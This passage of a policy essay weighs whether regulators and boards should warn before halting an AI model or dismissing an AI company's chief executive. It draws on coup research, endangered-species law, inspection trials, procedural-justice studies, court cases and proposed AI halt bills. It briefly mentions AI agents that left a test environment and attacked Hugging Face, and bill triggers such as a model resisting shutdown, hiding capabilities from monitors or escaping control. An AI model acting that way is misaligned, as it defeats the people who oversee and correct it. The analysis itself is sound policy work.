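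Now suppose the board dismisses the chief executive before anyone hears of the plan, and names a successor the engineers respect. The same ten engineers sign the letter. But the next ten expect the dismissal to stand and don't want to resign for nothing, so they wait for more names and the letter stops at ten. The engineers have changed only their guess about what everyone else will do, not their opinion of the chief executive.

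Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, which the political scientist Naunihal Singh defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Singh's *Seizing power* uses the idea to explain why some military coups succeed, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

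Officers in Ghana told Singh that they joined whichever side they expected to win, because they wanted to avoid a civil war and keep their soldiers alive. They said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh was arguing against two older theories, one that the stronger or more skilful side wins a coup, as in a battle, and another that the side more popular among officers wins, as in an election.

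Plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished before it is, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a radio station because a broadcast tells every officer at once that the coup has succeeded, and each officer knows the others have heard it too. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that social media spreads news too slowly and unevenly to do this, because "coups happen in hours".

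A warning gives a leader time to make their removal look harder than it is. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) presents a mathematical model in which a government falls if enough citizens act against it, but can pay for propaganda that makes it look harder to overthrow than it is. A chief executive with three days' notice could similarly collect public promises of support from investors before the board votes.

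### How well the comparison with coups holds

Senior officers have the contacts to make a coup look settled, and their coups succeed more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) presents a newer list of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. This fits Singh's theory, but elite officers may also command more troops or face less resistance, so the difference does not rule out the theory that coups are battles.

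Albrecht and colleagues count only overt attempts, so their figures also leave out plots that the government discovered and stopped in advance, which are the cases that matter most for the question of notice. Nobody can tell from such data how often a leak defeats a coup.

Reviewers have found other weaknesses in Singh's book. Danny Orbach, in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), points out that the book draws seven of its eight case studies from Ghana and plays down ideology. In February 1936, for example, rebel officers occupied central Tokyo and some generals were sympathetic, but the revolt became hopeless when the emperor ordered the army to suppress it, because the officers believed his authority was divine. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, suggests that soldiers may believe a plotter's broadcast only if they already think the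 government is illegitimate.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the hardest case for Singh to explain. The plotters took over a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Similarly, a board can close a dismissed chief executive's work email but cannot stop him from phoning investors from home.

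Unlike a coup plotter, a board that dismisses a chief executive acts lawfully, but the company's staff face much the same choice as Singh's officers. Singh's theory supports speed and a convincing announcement more than secrecy. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and losing troops, and they called off their attack on parliament. OpenAI's directors also had an advantage, surprise, but they changed their interim chief executive within two days, which made the dismissal look unsettled.

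In April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for an uprising in a dawn video, with low-ranking soldiers standing behind him. The uprising failed. Singh said that a senior officer at his side would have made the video more credible. Similarly, a board's dismissal of a company's leader could be more credible if a successor and a major investor backed it in public. The coordination argument therefore also supports telling both of them in confidence beforehand.

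Coordination matters less when a regulator halts a model, because customers cannot restore it no matter how many want it back. An order to several developers at once would be an exception. Each would lose customers to any rival that ignored the order, so each might comply only if it expected the others to comply.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the southeastern United States. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a protected bird living on the land. But if the bird hasn't arrived yet, the owner can legally cut down the trees to keep it from settling there. In the 1980s and early 1990s, keeping enough forest for one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber.

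Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut their trees early to avoid the Act's restrictions. They compared cutting on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990 with the number of woodpecker colonies nearby. A 50-year-old stand of pines had a 44.1% chance of being cut in that period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average in the birds' main area. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. A few owners probably made large changes while most made none. Ben Cone, one of those few, switched from cutting trees at 80 years old to cutting them at 40.

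Lueck and Michael estimate that the early cutting removed enough forest for 25 to 76 colonies. The estimate is uncertain because the link was statistically significant when they counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within five. And the owners were reacting to a general risk of regulation, not to a letter giving a date.

Reactions to an actual announcement seem to have been stronger. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) reports that landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes cut down mature pines after the wildlife agency told them it was looking for habitat to protect. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that the prospect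 of restrictions to protect an owl led landowners near Tucson, Arizona, to develop land about a year earlier. A drained wetland or a felled forest can take decades to recover, so these landowners defeated the rules on their own land.

But the effect was not permanent. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. The wildlife agency had roughly halved the amount of old forest it required for each colony in 1992, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who protected the birds they already had. These changes may explain why owners stopped cutting early. A regulator may therefore be able to make a warning safer by reducing what the target loses if it complies, for example by promising a quick retest of a halted model.

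### Inspections with and without warning

Hospital inspectors usually arrange their visits months ahead, and critics say this lets hospitals look better than they usually are. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this claim in a randomised trial of 23 Danish hospitals, reported in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*. All the hospitals received the date of a closing meeting and expected the inspection two days before it. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

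The inspectors checked 113 standards and recorded 16,202 results. Warned hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of checks, and surprised hospitals in 96.0%. The researchers had expected surprise inspections to double the failure rate, from 5% to 10%. Their margin of error excludes an effect that large, so the Danish hospitals apparently gained little from three extra months of warning.

This weakens the claim that people always exploit a warning. But the hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the results stayed private and could not affect their accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues mention an earlier Australian pilot in which more organisations looked likely to fail when inspectors gave short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* reports that Australia has since made short-notice inspections compulsory for all hospitals,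 and gives 48 hours as an example.

A landowner could save tens of thousands of dollars by felling trees, while a Danish hospital had nothing to save. An AI company facing a halt has as much reason to act as the landowners did, but whether it can act as effectively depends on the model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and wants to stay in business has no good equivalent of felling the trees.

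Surprise does not always prevent evasion either. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT without warning. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians quickly turned to tools that hide a user's location, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), because ChatGPT was still running in other countries. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers the whole period, found that searches for "VPN" returned to normal after the ban ended. A national regulator that wants a halt to be effective therefore needs the company to enforce it properly more than it needs surprise.

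### What people could do in an hour, a day or a week

| Action | How long it takes | Can the halting body undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to another model | An hour for simple uses, a week or more for a hospital | It has no reason to |
| The developer or its investors lobby officials | An hour | Yes, by refusing to give in |
| Anyone downloads weights that are already public | Minutes to hours | No |
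| The developer publishes its weights | Hours | No |
| A rival copies the model's answers | A day to get going | No |
| Users campaign against the halt | A day | Yes, by refusing to give in |
| The developer asks a court for a stay | A day to a week | Yes, if it wins in court |
| Investors fund a dismissed leader's new company | Days | Hardly ever |

Users can organise quickly, but a government that thinks it is protecting national security gives in more slowly than a company that wants to keep its customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). The security experts who wrote to Lutnick that month waited more than two weeks for Fable to return.

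Copying is more worrying because nobody can reverse it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The developers made more than 16 million requests from over 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude’s AI data*. MiniMax made over 13 million of the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Other accounts replaced blocked ones within hours, according to Just Security.

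A day's warning might still add little to what a rival can copy. If MiniMax had spread its requests evenly over three months, one more day would have added about 1%. A rival that knew the model was about to disappear would hurry, but it already had good reason to copy as fast as it could without being caught. A warning would matter more for a newly released model that rivals had had little time to copy.

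Downloading public weights is faster. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and about 13 minutes on one ten times as fast. If the weights have been public for months, the people most eager to misuse them probably have copies already. If they came out on the morning of the warning, it could lead thousands of people to download them by the evening.

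Useful actions therefore often take longer than irreversible ones, which are mostly quick. A company can start publishing its weights within an hour, but that isn't enough time to run the tests that might show the order is a mistake. If a company might publish, a very short warning is often worse than no warning or a full day's warning. The 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic would have had this problem if the company had wanted to release its weights, but it showed no sign of wanting to.

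Switching suppliers usually helps everyone except the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that customers who lost Fable could still use Claude Opus 4.8. But moving to another model takes work. Kreitmeir and Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare over 8,000 programmers in Italy, France and Austria. In the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to release new software, though their total activity did not fall. They recovered within the week. *Beyond Code* estimated a smaller immediate productivity drop of 8.7%.

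### When a warning is worth giving: an illustration

The following rule is the author's illustration, not a legal test. A halting body should warn the target for *t* hours if

e·W + S > h·t + r·L

The terms on the left are the benefits of a warning, and those on the right are its costs:

- *e* is the chance that a hearing exposes a mistake in time to prevent the halt;
- *W* is the cost of a wrongful halt;
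- *S* is the saving from shutting the model down in an orderly way;
- *h* is the expected harm for each hour the model stays on;
- *r* is the added chance that the halt fails because of the warning;
- *L* is the loss if it does fail.

The first term on each side is the same as in the earlier calculation illustrating *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The rule adds customers' need to prepare and the risk that opponents defeat the halt altogether.

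In two hypothetical cases, a regulator is considering giving 24 hours' warning before halting a model. Hospitals use the first model to write discharge notes, but it sometimes leaves out patients' allergies. It runs only on the developer's servers. The second model helps programmers, but testers have found that it can also break into the control systems of power stations, and its developer plans to publish the weights soon.

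| | Hospital model | Programming model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing a mistake (e) | 15% | 15% |
| Cost of a wrongful halt (W) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Saving from an orderly shutdown (S) | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Benefit of warning (e·W + S)** | **$11 million** | **$11 million** |
| Harm over 24 hours, at $100,000 an hour (h·t) | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Added chance of failure (r) | 1% | 5% |
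| Loss if the halt fails (L) | $50 million | $2 billion |
| **Cost of warning (h·t + r·L)** | **$2.9 million** | **$102.4 million** |
| Decision | Warn | Do not warn |

The benefits of a warning and the harm from a day's delay are the same for both models. The answers differ only because the developer of the programming model could publish its weights during that day. A warning would be worthwhile only if the regulator believed the chance of this was below about 0.43%, or one in 230.

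The regulator could instead immediately ban the developer from publishing the weights, then give a day's notice before halting the model. A mistaken ban would do the developer little harm, because the developer could publish a few days later. If the developer obeyed, the ban would also remove most of the danger of giving notice before the halt.

A longer warning can pass the test and still be worse than a shorter one. Suppose giving three days' warning instead of one would raise the chance of exposing the hospital model's mistake to 17%, and the saving from an orderly shutdown to $6 million. The benefit would rise by $1.8 million, from $11 million to $12.8 million, but the cost would rise by $4.8 million, from $2.9 million to $7.7 million, so the regulator should give one day.

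The rule also works for dismissing a chief executive, as long as *r* counts only the chance of failure that the warning adds. If a surprise dismissal would fail 60% of the time and an announced one 80% of the time, *r* is 20%. If a board hasn't prepared a successor or a public case for the dismissal, a warning may hurt its chances less than it thinks, because its plan would probably fail even without the warning.

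Money is a crude measure of deaths or lost trust, and the rule is of little use to someone who refuses to put a price on them. The rule also treats its terms as separate, though they often change together. For example, Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* that Fable's disputed ability was "widely available from other models". If so, leaving Fable on for another day would have done little extra harm, which favours a warning. But customers could also have replaced Fable more easily, so they would have gained less from a warning.

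### Where better numbers could come from

Regulators could estimate *e* by recording each proposed order, the target's reply, and whether the reply changed the decision. They should also record later reversals, since a company may find the decisive evidence only after the halt. Researchers could estimate *W* by repeating Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison after any halt that affects some customers but not others.

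The benefit of an orderly shutdown is the easiest term to measure. AI companies already take services offline for maintenance. A company could give a random half of its willing customers a day's notice of a planned outage, give the rest none, and compare how much work each group lost. Hospitals would instead need a drill in which the real model stayed available.

Testers could estimate the harm per hour by comparing the model with weaker ones, as Mowshowitz proposed for Fable, because an attacker who loses one model may switch to the next best.

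The added chance of failure is much harder to estimate. If a regulator warned 30 companies and none of them defeated the halt, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below the 0.43% needed for the programming model, the regulator would need about 700 warnings without a failure. No regulator will halt that many dangerous models under comparable conditions. For the worst dangers, officials will instead have to judge what the company could do, including who can copy the weights, how long copying takes, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop the copying.

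## Do people and courts accept a halt they were not consulted on?

A halt can overcome opposition on the first day and still fail a week later because the people affected won't accept it. Altman's dismissal failed this way. Supporters of a hearing think people accept a bad decision more readily if they were consulted first. Those who favor acting without warning think people mostly care whether they won or lost, and that a prompt explanation afterwards helps nearly as much as consulting them beforehand.

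Psychologists have tested parts of both claims, mainly on students and employees. Judges have had to answer the narrower question of whether an order can be lawful if nobody consulted the people it hurt.

### A say before, a say after, or none

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the most relevant experiment in 1990. Fewer than 200 undergraduates drew up class timetables in a laboratory, and the experimenter set a target for how many each should finish. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target. Others could give it only afterwards, knowing the target would not change. The rest had no say. The researchers also gave students useful information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine combinations.

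Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. Feeling in control of the target explained only some of the difference, so people seem to value being heard even when it changes nothing. Useful information also made the procedure seem fairer.

This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about notice. A hearing beforehand works better, but a body that has to act first can win back some goodwill by listening afterwards. It could probably win back more than the experimenter did, because a real review can overturn a halt. But the students had almost nothing to lose, and goodwill may be harder to win back from people with more at stake.

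Giving people a say can also backfire. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who had a say but kept getting a poor result sometimes felt worse treated than people who had no say. A regulator that has already decided might therefore do better to admit it than to hold a hearing for show.

### Workers who lose their jobs

In 1994 Joel Brockner, who studies management at Columbia University, and his colleagues reported surveys of people with much more at stake. Some had lost their jobs, some were about to, and some had kept theirs while colleagues left. The researchers counted advance notice as part of a fair procedure. In all three groups, a fair procedure made the most difference to the people with the worst outcomes. Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld found the same pattern in a 1996 review of 45 samples. Having its main product taken offline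 is a very bad outcome for a company, so this evidence suggests that the procedure should matter a good deal to it.

Unfair treatment may also lead to lawsuits. Lind and other researchers interviewed nearly 1,000 Americans who had recently lost their jobs. Brockner wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2006 that 1% of the interviewees who thought the process very fair had filed a claim for wrongful dismissal, compared with 17% of those who thought it very unfair. Some of that gap must have other causes, because someone who is suing has a reason to remember the process as unfair, and an employer that handles dismissals badly may also dismiss more people without good cause.

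*The Role of Justice in Organizations*, a 2001 review by Yochi Cohen-Charash and Paul Spector, combined 190 samples with 64,757 participants. It found that job performance and harmful behaviour at work were related mainly to whether people thought procedures were fair, and less to whether they thought outcomes were. Another large review that year, by Jason Colquitt and colleagues, combined 183 studies and found a correlation of about 0.6 between fair procedure and trust in the organisation, which means that one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in the other. Fair procedure was less closely related to what employees did, such as helping colleagues or performing well. Those correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Many of these studies also asked the same people about the fairness of procedures and about their own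 opinions or conduct, which tends to inflate the correlations.

Lind and Tom Tyler, another psychologist, concluded in the 1980s that fair procedure seems to affect what people think of an authority more than what they think of a particular decision. If so, a hearing may not persuade a company to accept the loss of its model, but it may make the company more cooperative with the regulator later.

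### Does feeling fairly treated make people comply?

Most of this research measures what people feel or say, but a body that orders a halt needs people to obey. Tyler studied how the two are connected. In a survey published in 1990, he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who did were more likely to say they obeyed the law.

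In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that such findings don't show that fair treatment causes compliance. Someone brought up to respect authority may both obey the law and think well of the police. The police may also be more polite to people who give them no trouble, in which case compliance causes fair treatment. Nagin and Telep accepted that the correlations were real but found no good evidence that people obey the law more when officials treat them differently.

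Tyler replied in the same journal that they were judging too soon. He thought experiments, and surveys that followed the same people over time, already pointed to a real effect.

In a later trial, reported in 2022, David Weisburd, Telep and colleagues studied 120 high-crime places in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They chose at random which officers would receive intensive training in treating people fairly. Crime fell by 14% in the places the trained officers patrolled, relative to the others, but residents of those places did not see the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may well have changed people's behaviour, but apparently not through the greater legitimacy that Tyler's theory describes.

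This means a regulator can't count on a hearing to make a company obey. A hearing may still be worth holding, mainly because it exposes mistakes whether or not the company feels better afterwards.

### How well students and workers stand in for AI companies

The research on layoffs fits the staff of an AI company best. After a board dismisses a chief executive, the employees are in much the same position as the workers Brockner studied who kept their jobs. They have to decide whether to trust the people in charge, with little evidence beyond how the board behaved. OpenAI's employees also had a share sale at stake, unlike those workers.

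The comparison is weaker for the company itself. Cropanzano (2001) reviews three explanations of why people care about fairness: it tends to bring them better results, they see it as a sign that the group values them, or they think it is right. Only the first clearly applies to a company, and a company has lawyers to work out whether resisting will benefit it. But people still make its decisions, and they can take offence, as both sides did over Fable.

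John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai came closer to this situation in a 1994 study of Australian nursing homes. Homes improved their compliance more after inspectors treated their managers as trustworthy. But the inspectors had chosen whom to trust, and they may have been good at spotting managers who would have improved anyway.

We can't learn much about governments from any of these experiments. When Fable went offline, Britain asked for an exemption. It would probably have wanted one just as much after a week of consultation, though it might have complained less in public.

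### The London Metal Exchange cancels a morning's trading

Court cases involve the right kind of parties, though they show what judges will accept, not how the losing side feels. The most useful British case concerns nickel trading on the London Metal Exchange (LME), a private company whose decisions judges can review because it performs a public function in running the market.

In early March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel rose quickly. Tsingshan, a large Chinese producer, had bet heavily that the price would fall, and needed more and more money to keep the bet open. Nickel closed at about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March and about $48,000 on Monday. Soon after 6 a.m. on Tuesday it passed $100,000.

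The LME stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. Around noon it announced that it would also cancel every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. If the trades had stood, the exchange's clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion from its members to cover their losses, and the LME expected several of them to go bankrupt.

Traders who had sold at the high prices lost their profits. The hedge fund Elliott claimed $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million. They argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades, that its decision was irrational, and that it should have consulted the traders who would lose from it.

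The High Court rejected all of this in November 2023. The judges accepted that the LME had to act fast, and doubted that consulting traders would have told it much, because those who had sold high would obviously have wanted the trades to stand and those who had bought high would have wanted them cancelled. Elliott appealed, and the Court of Appeal also ruled for the LME in October 2024.

I think most people would agree that the exchange could stop trading without asking anyone.

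Cancelling finished trades is harder to defend, because the suspension had already stopped the price from rising and given the LME some time. Elliott could have explained its position in an hour. The LME's best answer is that its members already owed money on the morning's trades, so each hour of doubt made a bankruptcy more likely.

Although the courts excused the LME for consulting nobody in the emergency, its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined it about £9.2 million in March 2025 for poor preparation that had helped to cause the emergency. Only junior staff were on duty in the early hours of that Tuesday, and nobody had trained them to recognise a disorderly market. They did not alert senior managers in time, and they switched off limits that would have slowed the price rise.

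The court victory did not bring back the LME's customers either. Some traders accused the exchange of rescuing its friends, and trading in its nickel contracts fell sharply for the rest of the year.

### The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk

American judges have disagreed about notice in a case involving the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

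On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use another law to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump announced online that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each citing a different law, and sued in two courts on 9 March.

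Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the measures on 26 March. She applied the *Mathews* factors and found that Anthropic had probably been entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The company knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had not seen the factual case for calling it a security risk until it read a memo during the lawsuit. According to the memo, Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it could not reach the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could.

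Lin also saw no emergency. The Pentagon had used Claude on the same terms for over a year and planned to take six months to remove it. The only urgency she found was "self-imposed" by Hegseth's ultimatum. In her final ruling in August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she confirmed that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. She relied partly on a decision from earlier that month about Hesai, a Chinese company the Pentagon had put on a public list of military companies. Unless officials can show a particular need for speed, they must first tell the company, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Lin accepted that officials could often skip these steps for a foreign enemy or a real emergency.

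The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same three judges decided the case two to one in September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

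The law in that case normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. But an agency head can "temporarily delay" notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and must then give it as soon as practicable. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given the company a fair chance to object. It also pointed to a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. That dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

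Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Her dissent was not about notice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

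Lin has the better argument about urgency. When Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, he could also have sent the company the case against it. Three days would have been enough for a reply, because the government filed the memo in court on about 17 March and Anthropic answered it by the 20th. By the summer the government had stopped defending the memo's main claim. The appeals court's deference is easier to understand if Claude was being used in a war, since judges can't easily tell how much a few days' doubt would matter to a commander.

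Few of the people who had to carry out the ban waited to find out whether it was fair. Several agencies dropped Claude within days, and many defence contractors looked for ways to do the same. The government's lawyer later told Lin that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but contractors had reason to fear losing military work even if the ban was not legally binding. This supports Nagin and Telep's doubts, since people can comply with an order without thinking it legitimate.

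### What courts want in return for skipping a hearing

The two earlier European cases, on Bank Mellat and Kadi, belong beside these.

| Case | Urgent, in the court's view? | When the target got reasons | Did the court excuse the lack of a prior hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadi, 2008 | Yes, he could have moved the money | Never | Yes, but it annulled the freeze for lack of reasons |
| Bank Mellat, 2013 | No | With the order | No |
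| LME nickel, 2023 and 2024 | Yes | The same day | Yes |
| Anthropic in California, 2026 | No | During the lawsuit | No |
| Anthropic in Washington, 2026 | Yes | Promptly, the court found | Yes |

In all five cases, the court excused the lack of a hearing only when it believed the urgency was real. The chance to sue later was not enough to excuse the British Treasury or, in California, the Pentagon. Whether the authorities gave reasons mattered separately, as Kadi's case shows. Five cases from different legal systems can't establish a rule, but the judges asked much the same questions in all of them.

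The courts disagree about how closely to check a claim of urgency. Lin looked for evidence from the days before the order and found none, while the judges in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. A regulator that wants to pass the stricter test should write down, before it acts, what harm it expects during the time a hearing would take. The Fable order would have been easier to defend on this point than the Pentagon's designation, because officials could name a danger that had appeared that week.

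A court that excuses the procedure may still strike down an order for another reason, as the Swiss court did when it found no legal power to cancel Credit Suisse's bonds. Later review is also often slow. The nickel traders waited 20 months for a first judgment. Lin issued her first order against the Pentagon in only 17 days, but even that is almost as long as the 19 days Fable was offline.

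## How AI bills, laws and company procedures order notice, halt and review

Officials halted Fable with an export-control rule, and the Pentagon used supply-chain laws against Anthropic. None of those laws sets out a procedure for halting an AI model, so the arguments about notice began only after officials had issued the orders. Three American proposals would set the procedure in advance.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Perez reports that it has one cosponsor and went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House the same month. Congress had passed neither bill by late October. Anthropic had shared its own draft bill privately with a few congressional offices before Politico published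 it on 16 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft has no sponsor or bill number and that its "Findings" section is blank.

The EU AI Act is already law. Perez reports that some of the national authorities' powers over high-risk AI systems took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

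| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | European Commission |
| Whose advice comes first | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | An under secretary for AI security | An independent evaluator | The Commission may open talks with the company |
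| What must happen before the halt | No notice or hearing | Notice and a chance to fix the fault and be heard, unless there is no time | Commerce makes a detailed case to the court | At least 10 working days for the company to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Does a challenge suspend the order? | A petition to the department does not | Only if a court says so | No halt begins until the court agrees | Only if a court says so |
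| When review comes | Department answers within a week; a court can review at once | Department decides within 40 days; a court can review only a final order | The court decides before the halt | Promptly after an urgent measure |
| How the halt ends | No rule | It lapses after 45 days, or 90 if final, or when the developer meets stated criteria | After 45 days at first | No fixed time limit |
| Closest view | Act first | Hearing first, except in an emergency | Hearing first, before a judge | Hearing first, except in an emergency |

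### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but nobody would have to warn the company. The order could cover anything from one suspicious account to the whole model, as long as it was proportionate to the incident.

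The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the halt would continue in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before doing so.

People who favour acting without warning usually promise to explain afterwards, but the bill is weak on explanation. The Secretary would have to report the grounds for the order to Congress, with no deadline, but not to the company. The company might have to write its petition within 48 hours without knowing the exact grounds, and might then get no reply. The bill does require notice and a hearing before the department can fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying, though the halt itself could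 easily cost the company more.

The list of covered incidents limits the power somewhat. A model must have interfered with an order to shut it down, hidden a capability from its monitors, pursued a goal that nobody intended, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Companies can read this list in advance, so the bill partly does what supporters of published triggers want. But most of these events are already emergencies. A way to bypass a model's safeguards, like the one that led to the Fable halt, would probably not count until someone had used it to do serious damage.

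The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI might have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face did not count because it began during a test. The department would have had a stronger case that it did count. The bill's main example of testing is red-teaming, which it describes as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

### The FRONTIER Act

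The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred. The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. The procedure has five main steps:

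1. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the fault and be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and deliver the explanation with the order.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger and state what would end the order.
3. Within three days the Secretary sends Congress a copy, along with any explanation for skipping the notice.
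4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer all the information it relied on, and prove that the evidence is adequate.
5. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that only after a new finding.

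The written explanation in the first step is much like what Judge Lin looked for in the Pentagon's case and did not find. But the bill sets no minimum notice period, so 90 minutes might be enough.

The emergency exception is also oddly narrow. Courts have excused officials from giving a warning that would help the target escape, as with the yacht in Puerto Rico, but the FRONTIER Act mentions only a lack of time as a reason to skip notice. If officials feared that a developer would publish its model's weights once warned, they could first forbid only the publication, since an order can cover a single means of access, but they would have to give notice of that order too. The penalties of up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison would not deter publication during the notice period, because no order would be in force yet. The Secretary would probably argue that the likely publication makes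 the danger imminent, which is plausible, but the text does not clearly say so.

Review is the bill's weakest part. Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on 1 March and asks for a hearing the next day. The department can take until 1 April to decide, and the order can run until 8 April. No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the order lapse on 8 April, no judge will decide whether there were good grounds for it, and the developer will have lost 38 days of business, twice as long as Fable was offline.

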